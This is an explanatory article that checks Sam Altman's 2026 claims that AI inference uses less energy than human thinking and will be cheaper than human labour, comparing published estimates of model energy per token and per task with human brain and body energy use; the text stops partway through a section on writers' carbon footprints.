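# Sam Altman's claim that AI work takes less energy than human work and will cost less

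## What did Altman say, and to whom?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In early 2026 he told the magazine Forbes India that AI models are already energy-efficient compared with a person thinking, and that AI will be cheaper than human labour for writing software. The claims about energy and cost are separate, and a reader can accept either one without the other. Later accounts combined them into a bolder claim that AI already does expert work for less than people charge.

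Altman ran Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches young companies, from 2014 to 2019, according to the speaker biography in Webex's *Frontier Models & AI*. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It has since become a business, which Forbes' profile *The Alchemist of AI* (2026) valued at $500 billion. Altman therefore sells the product he was comparing with people, which is a good reason to check his figures but does not make them wrong.

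### The terms

A model like those behind ChatGPT uses energy in two phases. In *training*, which happens once for each model, engineers run an enormous amount of text through the system and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts text well. *Inference* means running the finished model to produce an answer or carry out a task, and it happens every time a user asks a question.

A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. It is about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word letter is roughly 1,000 tokens. The model does a new round of computation for each token it writes, which makes energy per token a natural measure of its efficiency. The measure suits people much less well because they don't think in tokens, and anyone comparing the two has to decide how much human thought equals one token.

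A *watt-hour* (Wh) is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. Altman wrote in a June 2025 essay, quoted by Willison (2025), that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second.

An average query can be a poor guide to a long job. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and may use thousands of tokens to produce one paragraph. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. To fix a faulty program, it might read the files, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again, using more tokens at each step. Altman expects such jobs to get longer. Fortune (2026) reported that at a summit held by the investment company BlackRock in March, he predicted that people would very soon trust agents with work lasting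 days or weeks.

The energy of a whole task is then a simple product:

energy per task = energy per token × number of tokens the task takes

A model that uses less energy per token than a person can still use more energy on a task if it needs many more tokens to finish. For example, if it uses a tenth as much energy per token but needs more than ten times as many tokens, it uses more energy than the person.

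### The briefing

Both of Altman's claims come from Forbes India's report of an editors' briefing. The wording is preserved in *AI is already far more energy efficient than humans at inference*, a forum post by Parkinsond that copies the passage onto MalwareTips, a computer-security site. The post is undated and doesn't say when the briefing took place, so the most precise date available is "early 2026".

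Some later accounts cite only "Forbes" as the source of the remarks, which points readers to the wrong magazine. The American Forbes interviewed Altman separately, at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, for a profile in its February/March issue. Business Standard's *Sam Altman succession plan* (2026) reported on 5 February that he talked in that interview of one day handing OpenAI over to AI models.

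The Forbes India briefing most likely took place in New Delhi in the third week of February, when Altman was in the city for the India AI Impact Summit. On 18 February, OpenAI (2026) launched a programme for India, where it counted more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users. The next day, Altman spoke to reporters on the sidelines of the summit, according to IANS's *India’s AI opportunity is amazing* (2026). The newspaper Mint also attended a press roundtable around this time, which Das (2026) covered in *India set to benefit as AI costs plunge*, published on 20 February. The "editors' briefing" and the "roundtable" could easily be the same event.

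The two reports also cover similar subjects. Upstox's *India adopting AI faster than any country* (2026) gives the fullest account of Thursday's remarks, and Hyderabad Mail's *Sam Altman says AI work cheaper than experts* gives a long summary of what he told "Forbes". In both, Altman predicts that India may soon be the largest market for OpenAI's coding products, expects AI to take over part of some jobs and transform others completely, and tells schools to change how they teach. Some subjects appear in only one report: age limits for social media and Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres, in Upstox, and the privacy of personal agents in Hyderabad Mail. A chief executive on a short visit also tends to give the same answers at every event. The overlap therefore makes it probable, but not certain, that Forbes India was reporting Thursday's session.

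Altman's other remarks that week were friendlier to his hosts. He told reporters that he knew of no country adopting AI more vigorously, and India was OpenAI's fastest-growing market for Codex, its system for writing software. Millennium Post's *What’s happening in India with AI is really amazing* reports that he named adaptability and fluency with AI tools as the essential skills. Hyderabad Mail reports that he went further and said coding is no longer the primary skill. On education, he recalled the worry about internet search when it was new, and argued that teachers should assume their students have AI and ask more of them. Upstox quoted him as saying, "When the tools get better, the expectations have to go up."

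### Energy and money in one answer

Forbes India asked Altman whether AI would cost less than human labour for coding, and he replied, "It will absolutely be cheaper." He then complained that people wrongly compare all the energy used to train a model with the energy a human uses for a single inference. A person also takes a lot of energy to train, he said, and when he repeated the argument he cited two decades' worth of food. He added that the models are "already, surprisingly, efficient per token at inference time" compared with the tokens a human generates in thinking.

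Altman himself was the first to mix energy with money. When asked about cost, he answered in five words, then spent the rest of his reply on energy, as if that supported his answer.

Altman's claim about energy gives very little support to his claim about cost. If electricity costs 15 US cents a kilowatt-hour, his figure of 0.34 Wh for an average query works out to about five thousandths of a cent, so a dollar buys enough electricity for nearly 20,000 queries. The price customers pay also has to cover other expenses, such as chips, buildings, engineers and the training of the next model. Energy has even less to do with the cost of human work, since programmers aren't paid according to how much energy they use. A model could use more energy than a person on some job and still be far cheaper, because electricity costs little compared with skilled time. It could also cost more despite using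 less energy, if an engineer had to spend an afternoon fixing what it wrote.

Each claim is also narrower than it sounds. The energy claim is about the present and covers only inference, measured per token. Altman called the models surprisingly efficient relative to a person but gave no ratio. The title of Parkinsond's post includes the words "far more", but the sentences the post quotes from him do not. He also did not define the human token, a unit the claim depends on.

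Altman's claim about cost is a prediction, and he gave no date or price. He was answering a question about coding, so applying the claim to law, medicine or management would stretch it. He also did not say whether he meant that a line of code would be cheaper or a working program that somebody is willing to ship. In a statement on how customers should choose between its models, OpenAI said that customers do not buy tokens for their own sake, and that the right measure is "the cost of a successful outcome", which includes retries, oversight and errors as well as the price of tokens.

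In the same week, Das quoted Altman making a similar-sounding claim, that AI "can become absolutely cheaper for India to use at scale". Altman was comparing what Indian customers would pay for AI with what they already paid, not with human wages, although the price of AI does affect any later comparison with wages. At the same roundtable, he rejected the idea that companies like his would "kill" software and technology services firms, even as AI automates large parts of their core work.

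### The milder version

On Friday 20 February Altman put the energy claim more cautiously in an onstage interview with the Indian Express, another newspaper. He said AI had "probably already caught up on an energy efficiency basis", according to a report by the technology site TechCrunch quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Would Like To Remind You That Humans Use a Lot* (2026). Catching up is a weaker claim than the "far more" in the forum post's title, and "probably" marks it as an estimate. He also changed the unit from the token to the query. A query can be a one-word greeting or a request for a whole program, so even this version doesn't specify which tasks he had in mind.

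MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reported that technology executives and sustainability advocates criticized the comparison. Most of the attention went to his remarks about how long a human takes to raise, and less to a concession he made in the same interview. According to Fortune (2026), he dismissed claims about ChatGPT's water use as "totally insane" but called concern about electricity use "fair", and said that the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. He thought the concern should be the total energy used by all queries rather than the energy used by a single one, according to the TechCrunch report reposted in PoweredbyAI's *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot* (2026).

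That concession is consistent with his other claims. If the energy used per query halves while the number of queries triples, total consumption rises by half. Altman can therefore be right that models are efficient while grid planners are right to worry. A data centre can strain the local electricity supply even if each token takes less energy than a human thought.

### How "will be" became "is"

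In late March 2026 other outlets retold the Forbes India interview and expanded the claim. An undated version in Hyderabad Mail goes furthest. It reports Altman as saying that models at the inference stage can deliver work comparable to an expert's at lower cost, that AI is becoming more efficient per unit of output, and that "even task-wise" it "remains cheaper".

The retelling differs from the forum post in several ways. It uses "inference" in a sentence about cost, though Altman used the word in his sentence about energy. It replaces his "will" with "remains", which implies that AI has been cheaper for some time. It changes the token to the task, without counting how many tokens a task takes, and widens coding, the subject of the question, to intellectual work in general. It also adds a claim about quality. In the quoted answer, Altman compared the energy and cost of machine and human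 work but did not say whether the machine's work was as good as an expert's.

Hyderabad Mail gave no direct quotation for the claim that AI is already cheaper task by task, and in the quotations that survive, Altman claims much less. He may have said something closer to it elsewhere in the briefing, since the newspaper was summarising a longer conversation and the forum post preserves only a few sentences of it.

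In the same story, however, Altman said that AI services are more expensive to deliver than traditional internet services, and that the companies selling them have to make their finances sustainable, partly by winning customers in markets like India. A low price today could therefore reflect a company's wish to win those customers as much as a low cost of doing the work.

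## How much electricity does an AI model use on a task?

Altman gave no figures when he compared the energy that models and people use per token. Researchers can now estimate fairly well that a model uses about a third of a watt-hour on an ordinary chat answer, or roughly 2 joules per token written. They know far less about long jobs such as fixing a program, and their estimates range from tens of watt-hours to several hundred.

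### Where the electricity goes

Models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A server holds several GPUs alongside ordinary processors, memory and fans. When a request arrives, the GPUs first process the whole prompt, a step called *prefill*. They can work on all of the prompt's tokens at the same time, so this step is quick but draws a lot of power. *AgentStop* (2026), a study of AI agents on consumer devices, includes a power recording from a laptop on which a coding agent was fixing a program. The GPU's power jumped each time the model processed new text, then settled at a lower level while the model wrote.

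A model writes more slowly than it reads, because each token it writes depends on the ones before it. To produce each token, the GPUs have to fetch from memory the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A model that uses 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, moves 54 gigabytes to write one token, or about three quarters of a word. Fetching the weights takes longer than the calculations, so a GPU serving a single user spends much of its time waiting for data while still drawing power.

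*Batching* reduces the energy used per token. Once a GPU has loaded the weights from memory, it can use them to write the next token for many users at once. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the saving on a server with two GPUs, running an openly available model with 27 billion weights. When the server worked on one maths problem at a time, it wrote about 48 tokens a second and used about 30 joules per token. Under a stream of 16 chat requests a second, it wrote 1,494 tokens a second and used 0.92 joules per token. The server drew almost the same total power in both cases.

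Memory and response speed limit the size of a batch. The server keeps a record of the text so far in each conversation, called the *KV cache*, so that it doesn't have to process everything again for each new token. This record takes up more memory as a conversation gets longer, so fewer conversations fit on the GPU together. A larger batch also makes every user wait a little longer for each token, so a provider that promises quick replies gives up some efficiency.

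In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, GPUs accounted for only 55–59% of the server's power, and processors, fans and losses in power conversion took most of the rest. A commercial provider also keeps spare machines running for surges in demand and has to cool the whole building. Engineers measure the building's overhead using *power usage effectiveness*, the electricity entering the data centre divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. A ratio of 1.1 means that cooling and other overhead add 10% to the electricity the computers use.

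Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a study from Microsoft, combined these quantities in a formula. In its simplest form it is:

energy per token (joules) = server power (watts) × overhead ÷ tokens written per second

For the busy server above, with an overhead of 1.1, that gives 1,375 watts × 1.1 ÷ 1,494 tokens a second, or about 1 joule per token. When Luo and colleagues ran the same model on the same server but sent it only one request a second, it drew 1,185 watts and wrote 401 tokens a second, or about 3.3 joules per token with the same overhead. Whether AI is "efficient per token", in Altman's phrase, therefore depends on how busy the data centre is as well as on the model.

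### An ordinary chat answer

Altman didn't explain how he got his figure of 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query. In the passage Willison quoted, Altman didn't say how long the average answer was, which models produced it, or whether the figure includes electricity for idle machines and cooling.

Google has published the most detailed measurement. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines behind the company's Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, ordinary processors and memory 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02. When they counted only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, the figure fell to 0.10 Wh. The 0.24 Wh figure excludes the outside network that carries the prompt,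 the user's phone or computer, and the energy used in training.

Outsiders can calculate a similar number. *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates it for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model in early 2025. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size, so Epoch AI assumed that it uses 100 billion weights for each token. Each weight takes about two calculations per token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion, or 100 trillion calculations. Epoch AI assumed the model runs on Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do nearly 1,000 trillion calculations a second and would finish in about a tenth of a second at full speed. Reading data from memory slows it down, so Epoch AI assumed a tenth of full speed, or about one second for the answer. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, the chip draws at most about 1,500 watts, and typically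 about 70% of that, or 1,050 watts. Over one second, that comes to 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh.

Epoch AI's estimate ranged from 0.1 to 4 Wh under other plausible assumptions about the model's size, the chips' speed and the length of the answer. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries published an estimate of 3 Wh, which the press repeated widely. It was ten times Epoch AI's main estimate of 0.3 Wh, largely because it assumed answers of 2,000 tokens and partly because it assumed older chips.

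*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses and adjusts them to cover the same parts of the system. Five of them describe the standard model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large deployment, and range from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours (Wh) per answer. Three of the five come from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which have a reason to prefer a low number, and the other two rest on assumptions about hardware that outsiders can't check. Still, separate groups using different methods got results within a factor of two of one another, which is good evidence that a short chat answer in 2025 took a few tenths of a watt-hour. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

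Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. Google's figure is therefore not a median of individual prompts. They chose a median because a small share of prompts, with very many tokens or on underused machines, use a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull up a mean. That is reasonable for describing an ordinary user, but the figure doesn't reflect long jobs, which most resemble work.

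In a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, the median query took 0.31 Wh, but serving a billion queries took 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or an average of 0.7 Wh each. Part of the difference is a 31% allowance for spare machines, networking and uneven demand, and the rest comes from queries that use much more energy than the typical one. Altman called his figure an average. If he meant the mean, it already includes ChatGPT's most energy-intensive queries and is more reassuring than Google's median, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether he did.

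### Two joules per token

Altman compared energy per token, so an answer's energy has to be divided by its length in tokens. A 500-token answer that uses 0.3 Wh, or 1,080 joules, takes about 2 joules per token. Neither Altman nor Google gave the length of a typical answer. If ChatGPT's average answer were 270 tokens, close to the average that Epoch AI cites from a large collection of chats, Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh would be about 4.5 joules per token.

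Measurements on openly available models suggest that 2 joules per token is about right for a large model. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models on recent Nvidia chips in *Where Do the Joules Go?* A model with 32 billion weights used only 0.15 joules per token in conversation, counting the GPU alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights, is probably closer in size to a leading commercial system. Oviedo and colleagues list a benchmark result of 7.45 Wh per query for DeepSeek-R1, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. That is about 2.4 joules per token on the GPUs, and perhaps 4 with the rest of the server and the building.

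### Why a task takes more than an answer

A reasoning model writes more tokens, and each token also tends to use more energy. Chung and colleagues found that models solving problems with reasoning switched on wrote 6,988 tokens on average, against 717 in ordinary conversation. Energy per response rose much more than length did, from 184 to 4,625 joules, a 25-fold increase. Energy per token rose because the GPU could run fewer of the longer sessions at once. With a 32-billion-weight model, it could handle 512 conversations but only 128 problem-solving sessions, so each token carried a larger share of the energy used to fetch the weights, and energy per token doubled.

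Energy use per token can also rise within a single long answer. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) found that when four reasoning models wrote very long answers, tokens near the end took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the beginning. Luo and colleagues found almost no difference in energy per token with reasoning on or off, probably because their server handled one problem at a time, so its batch could not shrink.

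The extra energy used for reasoning doesn't always improve the answer. When Yang and Armour ran the same model with and without reasoning in 44 comparisons, reasoning increased energy use 3.7-fold on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The score fell in eight comparisons, partly because models reached the length limit before finishing. Even among models that correctly answered more than 80% of the questions on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, GPU energy ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh per correct answer. Oviedo and colleagues estimated that a large model in an efficient data centre uses a median of 3.9 Wh for long queries of about 5,000 tokens, roughly 13 times their figure for ordinary chat.

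A long prompt also uses energy before the model starts its answer. In the standard design, the model compares every token in the prompt with the others, so doubling the length of a very long prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Epoch AI estimated that a query with a 500-token answer uses 2.5 Wh if the prompt is 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, and 40 Wh if it is 100,000 tokens, about 200 pages. The 40 Wh works out to 288 joules per token written, so the figure of 2 joules per token is far too low for such a task. Better algorithms can reduce the energy used by long prompts, and some companies have probably adopted them already.

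At each step of a job, a coding agent sends the model a long prompt containing the job's history, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its last command. Providers avoid most of the repeated work by keeping the KV cache (the model's stored calculations) from the previous step, so old text takes a fraction of the energy that new text does. But the model may process the same text dozens of times, so this energy can still add up.

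In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026), a software developer, analysed their own logs from Claude Code, the coding agent made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The median session involved five typed messages, 24 model calls and 592,439 tokens. Couch estimated that this session used 41 Wh and that a median day, often with two or three agents running at once, used 1,300 Wh. The token counts come from the logs, but Couch called the energy estimates "napkin math". Couch took Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a very long prompt and used Anthropic's prices to divide it among the kinds of token. This gave about 7 joules for each token written, 1.4 for each new token read and 0.14 for each token re-read from the cache.

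Zeke Hausfather, who works for the payments company Stripe, reported much heavier use in August 2026, in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. Over eight weeks, 1,138 prompts to Claude Code set off more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. The agent re-read 96% of those tokens from the cache, and the model wrote only 0.4%. Hausfather estimated that this used about 170 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. The total works out to about 48 joules per token written, more than 20 times the figure for chat.

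Luo and colleagues measured an agent's electricity use directly instead of estimating it from logs. The agent used 2,989 kilojoules (830 Wh) per task on 50 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. At the server's average power of 1,406 watts, that is about 35 minutes of work per task. The model wrote around 51,000 tokens per task, at 58 joules each. While the agent ran commands and tests, GPU power fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the rest of the server stayed busy.

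A commercial service running the same model would use less than 830 Wh, because other users' requests would fill those gaps. At the server's 0.92 joules per token under a full load of chat, writing 51,000 tokens would take only 13 Wh. That estimate is too low because it leaves out the energy needed to process the agent's growing history and run its tools. In a busy data centre, this small model would use somewhere between 13 and 830 Wh, and a larger model would use more.

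An agent that processes fewer tokens doesn't necessarily use less electricity. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compares several software agents and reports that HyperAgent, which processed the fewest tokens, used the most energy. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a research review, says that measuring only the main model call may understate an agent's consumption, because one request can also trigger searches, checks and calls to other models. How to measure the electricity used for a whole task is still an open question.

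The central estimates collected by Bahi put these jobs on a single scale:

| Job | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Compared with a short chat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| Chat over a document of about 10,000 tokens | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 8.5 times |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 times |
| Prompt of about 100,000 tokens | 40 | none given | about 120 times |
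| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 times |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | about 6,300 times |

The lower rows are less reliable than the upper ones. The figure for an agent task is Hausfather's own estimate, so it doesn't independently confirm that estimate. The figure for a developer's day combines Hausfather's logs with Couch's. Both are heavy users, and neither could measure how much energy a single token uses. The reasoning figure comes almost entirely from one modelling study.

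### The models of late 2026

No outside researcher has metered the leading commercial models of late 2026, and the older figures could be too high or too low for them. Efficiency has improved quickly. Elsworth and colleagues reported that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, mostly through better models. Chung and colleagues found that Nvidia's B200 chip typically used 35% less energy than the H100 to run the same language model at the same speed. Yang and Armour cut GPU energy by about a quarter, with almost no loss of quality, by storing the models' weights less precisely. But companies have also built larger models and let them reason for longer, which uses more energy. Two joules per token is a sensible starting point for a large model in a busy data centre, but the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

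The number of tokens in a job is at least as uncertain. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first assumed that an agent would need about 140 million tokens to do the equivalent of eight hours' work. It later lowered the estimate to about 10 million, based on data from real agent sessions. Hausfather's usage averaged about 53 Wh per million tokens. At that rate, the revision lowers the electricity needed for a day's work from 7.4 kWh to about 0.5 kWh.

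The companies could narrow these ranges but have published little. Among the sources Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral AI give figures per query, and Mistral's cover emissions and water, not energy. Anthropic had released no figure per prompt or per token when Hausfather wrote in August 2026. In February, Willison complained of the major laboratories' refusal "to fully quantify their energy usage". Bahi found no provider that had published energy measurements for its agents or for re-reading cached text. Cached text makes up nearly all of the tokens in Hausfather's logs. If a provider published how much energy a current model uses for each token it reads, re-reads and writes, users could work out most of an agent's electricity use from their own logs.

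## Does a person use more energy than a model on the same task?

In Delhi, Altman proposed comparing the energy a trained model needs to answer a question "versus a human", according to the TechCrunch report that PoweredbyAI reposted. A model in a busy data centre uses less energy to write a word than a person does, even when counting only the energy used by the person's brain. In the best measurements of whole professional jobs, one capable model used more energy than a person's brain but less than the whole body.

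### What to count for a person

An *accounting boundary* is the choice of which energy uses to include in a comparison. For a person, the narrowest sensible boundary is the brain. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing from Argonne National Laboratory, puts the brain's power at about 20 watts and the whole body's at about 100. Over an eight-hour working day, the brain uses 0.16 kWh and the body 0.8 kWh. The whole-body figure matches an ordinary diet, since 100 watts over 24 hours is 2.4 kWh, or a little over 2,000 kilocalories.

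The widest of the three boundaries adds the workplace and the commute. *Joules-to-GDP*, a Stanford-led study (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), puts a laptop in active use at 20–40 watts, so it adds little, about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour a day.

The office uses much more energy. *MADP* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to process invoices, assumes that an office building uses 160 kWh per square metre a year and that each worker occupies 10 square metres for 220 days a year. That is 7.3 kWh per worker per working day. The paper doesn't give the energy used in commuting, but it puts a worker's daily emissions at 3.5 kg of carbon dioxide, including travel. At its rate of 0.3 kg per kWh, the office accounts for about 2.2 kg. If the other 1.3 kg came from a petrol car, the commute would burn just over half a litre of fuel, or about 5 kWh.

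The body, office and commute add up to roughly 13 kWh a day, about 16 times the figure for the body alone. This total mixes food, electricity and petrol, which have different environmental effects, and it doesn't apply to a programmer who works from home.

### Word for word

A person's energy per token, like a server's, is power divided by the number of tokens produced each second. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 200 tokens a minute, or 3.3 a second, so the brain uses 6 joules per token and the body uses 30. At 20 words a minute, a brisk pace for composing text, these figures rise to 45 and 225 joules. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, assumed that professional authors write only 300 words an hour, a rate attributed to Mark Twain.

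| Activity | Words per minute | Brain (joules per token) | Whole body (joules per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation at a typical pace | 200 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Slower speech | 150 | 6 | 30 |
| Brisk composing | 20 | 45 | 225 |
| An author's average output | 5 | 180 | 900 |

A model that uses 2 joules per token needs less energy than the person in every row. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, uses a similar working figure of 1.8 joules per token, within a range of about 0.4 to 7. At the top of that range, the model would use more energy than the brain of someone talking but far less than the brain of someone writing.

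Olin-Ammentorp reached the same result with different assumptions. He divided the brain's power by normal speaking rates and got about 6 joules per word. Twelve openly available models running on recent Nvidia chips used clearly less. The comparison somewhat overstated the models' energy per word, because it counted two tokens for every word and English text usually needs about one and a third.

So Altman is right about tokens, at least when people put their thoughts into words. But his comparison was with the tokens a human generates *in thinking*, which nobody knows how to count. An editor may look at a paragraph for ten minutes and then change one word. The editor's brain uses 12,000 joules in that time, and dividing that by a single token accounts for the quantity of text but ignores the judgement. A reasoning model might write 3,000 tokens before it suggests the same change. It would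 use far less energy per token than the editor, but its total would be 6,000 joules, which is only half as much as the brain used.

Olin-Ammentorp cites research that puts human output at about ten bits of information a second, whether people are speaking, solving a Rubik's cube or playing a video game. This rate can measure activity that produces no words, but it is a poor guide to how hard a problem was because it measures how fast someone acts.

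Counting actions doesn't solve the problem either. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents and people on the same tasks and found that, where both succeeded, the agents took 96.4% fewer actions and 88.3% less time. One agent action therefore replaced about 28 human ones, presumably because an agent can write a short program where a person clicks through a spreadsheet. Energy is a poor guide to the work done even when comparing models with each other. Yang and Armour tested 82 combinations of model and settings and found that 61 of them had an alternative that scored at least as well and used less energy.

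### From words to jobs

Whether a person or a model uses more energy on the same task depends on what is counted as the person's energy use. Suppose an agent writes a million tokens to do a job that would take a person a full day. At 2 joules per token, the agent would use 0.56 kWh. That is three and a half times what the person's brain uses in eight hours, but about 70% of what the whole body uses, and 4% of the total when the office and commute are included.

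The 2-joule figure also favors the agent. At the 48 joules per written token estimated from Hausfather's logs, a million tokens would take 13 kWh, as much as the worker, the office and the car use together. But few day-long jobs need a million tokens of new text, so 13 kWh is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

A more practical approach starts with the model's energy for a task and asks how long a person could work on the same amount. Bahi's central estimates give these break-even times:

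| Model's task | Model's energy (Wh) | Brain | Whole body | Body, office and commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 minute | 12 seconds | under 1 second |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 seconds |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 6 minutes |

The model uses less energy if the person would need longer than the time shown. Someone who already knows the capital of Peru can name it in two seconds, using less energy than the chatbot even when the whole body is counted. Drafting a 300-word letter takes a quarter of an hour at a brisk pace, and the chatbot uses far less energy than the person's brain alone would in that time. A coding agent uses less energy than a programmer's body if the repair would have taken the programmer an afternoon, but more if it would have taken twenty minutes.

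The person who instructs the model also uses energy. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (2025) counts the energy used by both the data centre and the operator's workstation in an AI-assisted office, because someone still has to find the files, start the process and check the output. The body of a person reading a chatbot's answer for a minute uses 1.7 Wh, five times the energy used to generate the answer.

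### Measurements on 220 professional tasks

Break-even times are useful only if we know how long the human work takes. Zeinali and colleagues had those times for 220 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments in 44 occupations. An expert had completed each task without AI and recorded the time. The researchers gave the same tasks to GLM 5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and measured the energy used by the processors, graphics chips and memory of the server that ran it.

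Another AI model then compared the two results blind. GLM 5.2 got credit for an expert's hours only if its work was judged at least as good as the expert's, but the energy of its failed attempts still counted. The average attempt used 0.43 megajoules, or 119 Wh. The averages give more weight to occupations that matter more to the American economy.

Zeinali and colleagues didn't calculate how much energy the experts' bodies used, but it can be calculated from their results. On average, each attempt by the model produced acceptable work that would take an expert 1.85 hours (the success rate multiplied by the expert time on successful tasks). In that time, a brain uses 37 Wh and a whole body uses 185 Wh. The model used about three times as much energy as the brain and two-thirds as much as the body.

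| Type of work | Expert hours delivered per attempt | Model (Wh) | Brain (Wh) | Whole body (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 4.2 | 138 | 84 | 422 |
| Software development | 2.9 | 99 | 59 | 294 |
| Management | 2.7 | 100 | 53 | 267 |
| Business and finance | 1.9 | 140 | 38 | 190 |
| Office administration | 1.3 | 168 | 25 | 126 |
| Healthcare | 0.9 | 124 | 17 | 86 |
| All types, weighted | 1.85 | 119 | 37 | 185 |

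GLM 5.2 used more energy than the expert's brain in all 13 of the researchers' types of work. It used more than the expert's whole body in healthcare, law, sales and office administration. Much of the difference between fields comes from how often the model failed. It matched the expert on 80% of software tasks but only 28% of healthcare tasks. In software development, the work Altman was asked about, the model used a third as much energy as the programmer's body. That figure comes from only five tasks, so it could easily change with a different five.

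Some choices in the experiment made the model use more energy than necessary. Zeinali and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3.6-27B, used 3.2 times as much energy on eight chips as on one, for work of nearly the same value. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, used 27 Wh per task and saved about two-thirds as many hours as GLM 5.2. That brings its energy use close to the brain's.

Other choices in the study favored the model. The meters didn't cover cooling, and the study left out the time an expert would need to check the work. A customer wouldn't have a finished expert version to compare against, so they would have to find the failures some other way. Running GLM 5.2 four times on each task and keeping any success raised the value of the output by 26% but quadrupled the energy to 489 Wh, about twice what an expert's body would have used on the same work. In a check of 32 tasks, human experts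 agreed with the AI judge on only 23.

The model compares less favorably with experts who also use AI. Experts who used Anthropic's Claude took about 23% less time, and GLM 5.2 matched their work about half as often as it matched unaided experts' work. For each megajoule it used, GLM 5.2 saved 3.82 hours of unaided work but only 1.34 hours of assisted work. The assisted experts' bodies would have used a little over half a megajoule to do the work the model did with one. This excludes Claude's electricity, which the researchers couldn't meter, so the assisted experts' real advantage was smaller and may have been zero.

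### Programming puzzles and mathematics

One earlier study appears to directly contradict Altman. *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (Cheung, Kaul and colleagues, 2025) compared people working alone with people using GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on 12 problems from the competitive programming site Codeforces. Using the model took 32.7 times as much energy on average.

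The choice of what to count explains nearly all of that ratio. Cheung and colleagues counted only a laptop drawing 4 watts for the human, and 11 Wh per query for the model, 80% of which was a share of the energy used in training. Counting only inference cuts the ratio to about 6.5. Also counting the programmer's brain raises the human side from 4 watts to 24, which makes the two almost equal. With the whole body counted, the person uses four times as much energy as the model. This recalculation leaves out the time people spent writing prompts, and including it would shift the result slightly in the unaided programmer's favour.

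Another matched comparison comes from AIME, the American mathematics contest that Yang and Armour used, which allows three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each. A contestant who answered them all correctly would use 4 Wh per question for the brain alone and 20 Wh for the whole body. Of the strong models in their tests, the most efficient used 1.5 Wh, less than the contestant's brain, and the least efficient used 50 Wh, more than the contestant's whole body. Most contestants get several questions wrong, so they use more energy per correct answer, which makes the comparison more favorable to the models.

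### The dispute over writers' carbon footprints

The idea that AI uses less energy than a person was circulating before Altman made the claim. A preprint of the paper by Tomlinson and colleagues reached a wide audience in 2023. According to VentureBeat, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted one of its charts and wrote that AI emitted 1,000 to 10,000 times less carbon dioxide.

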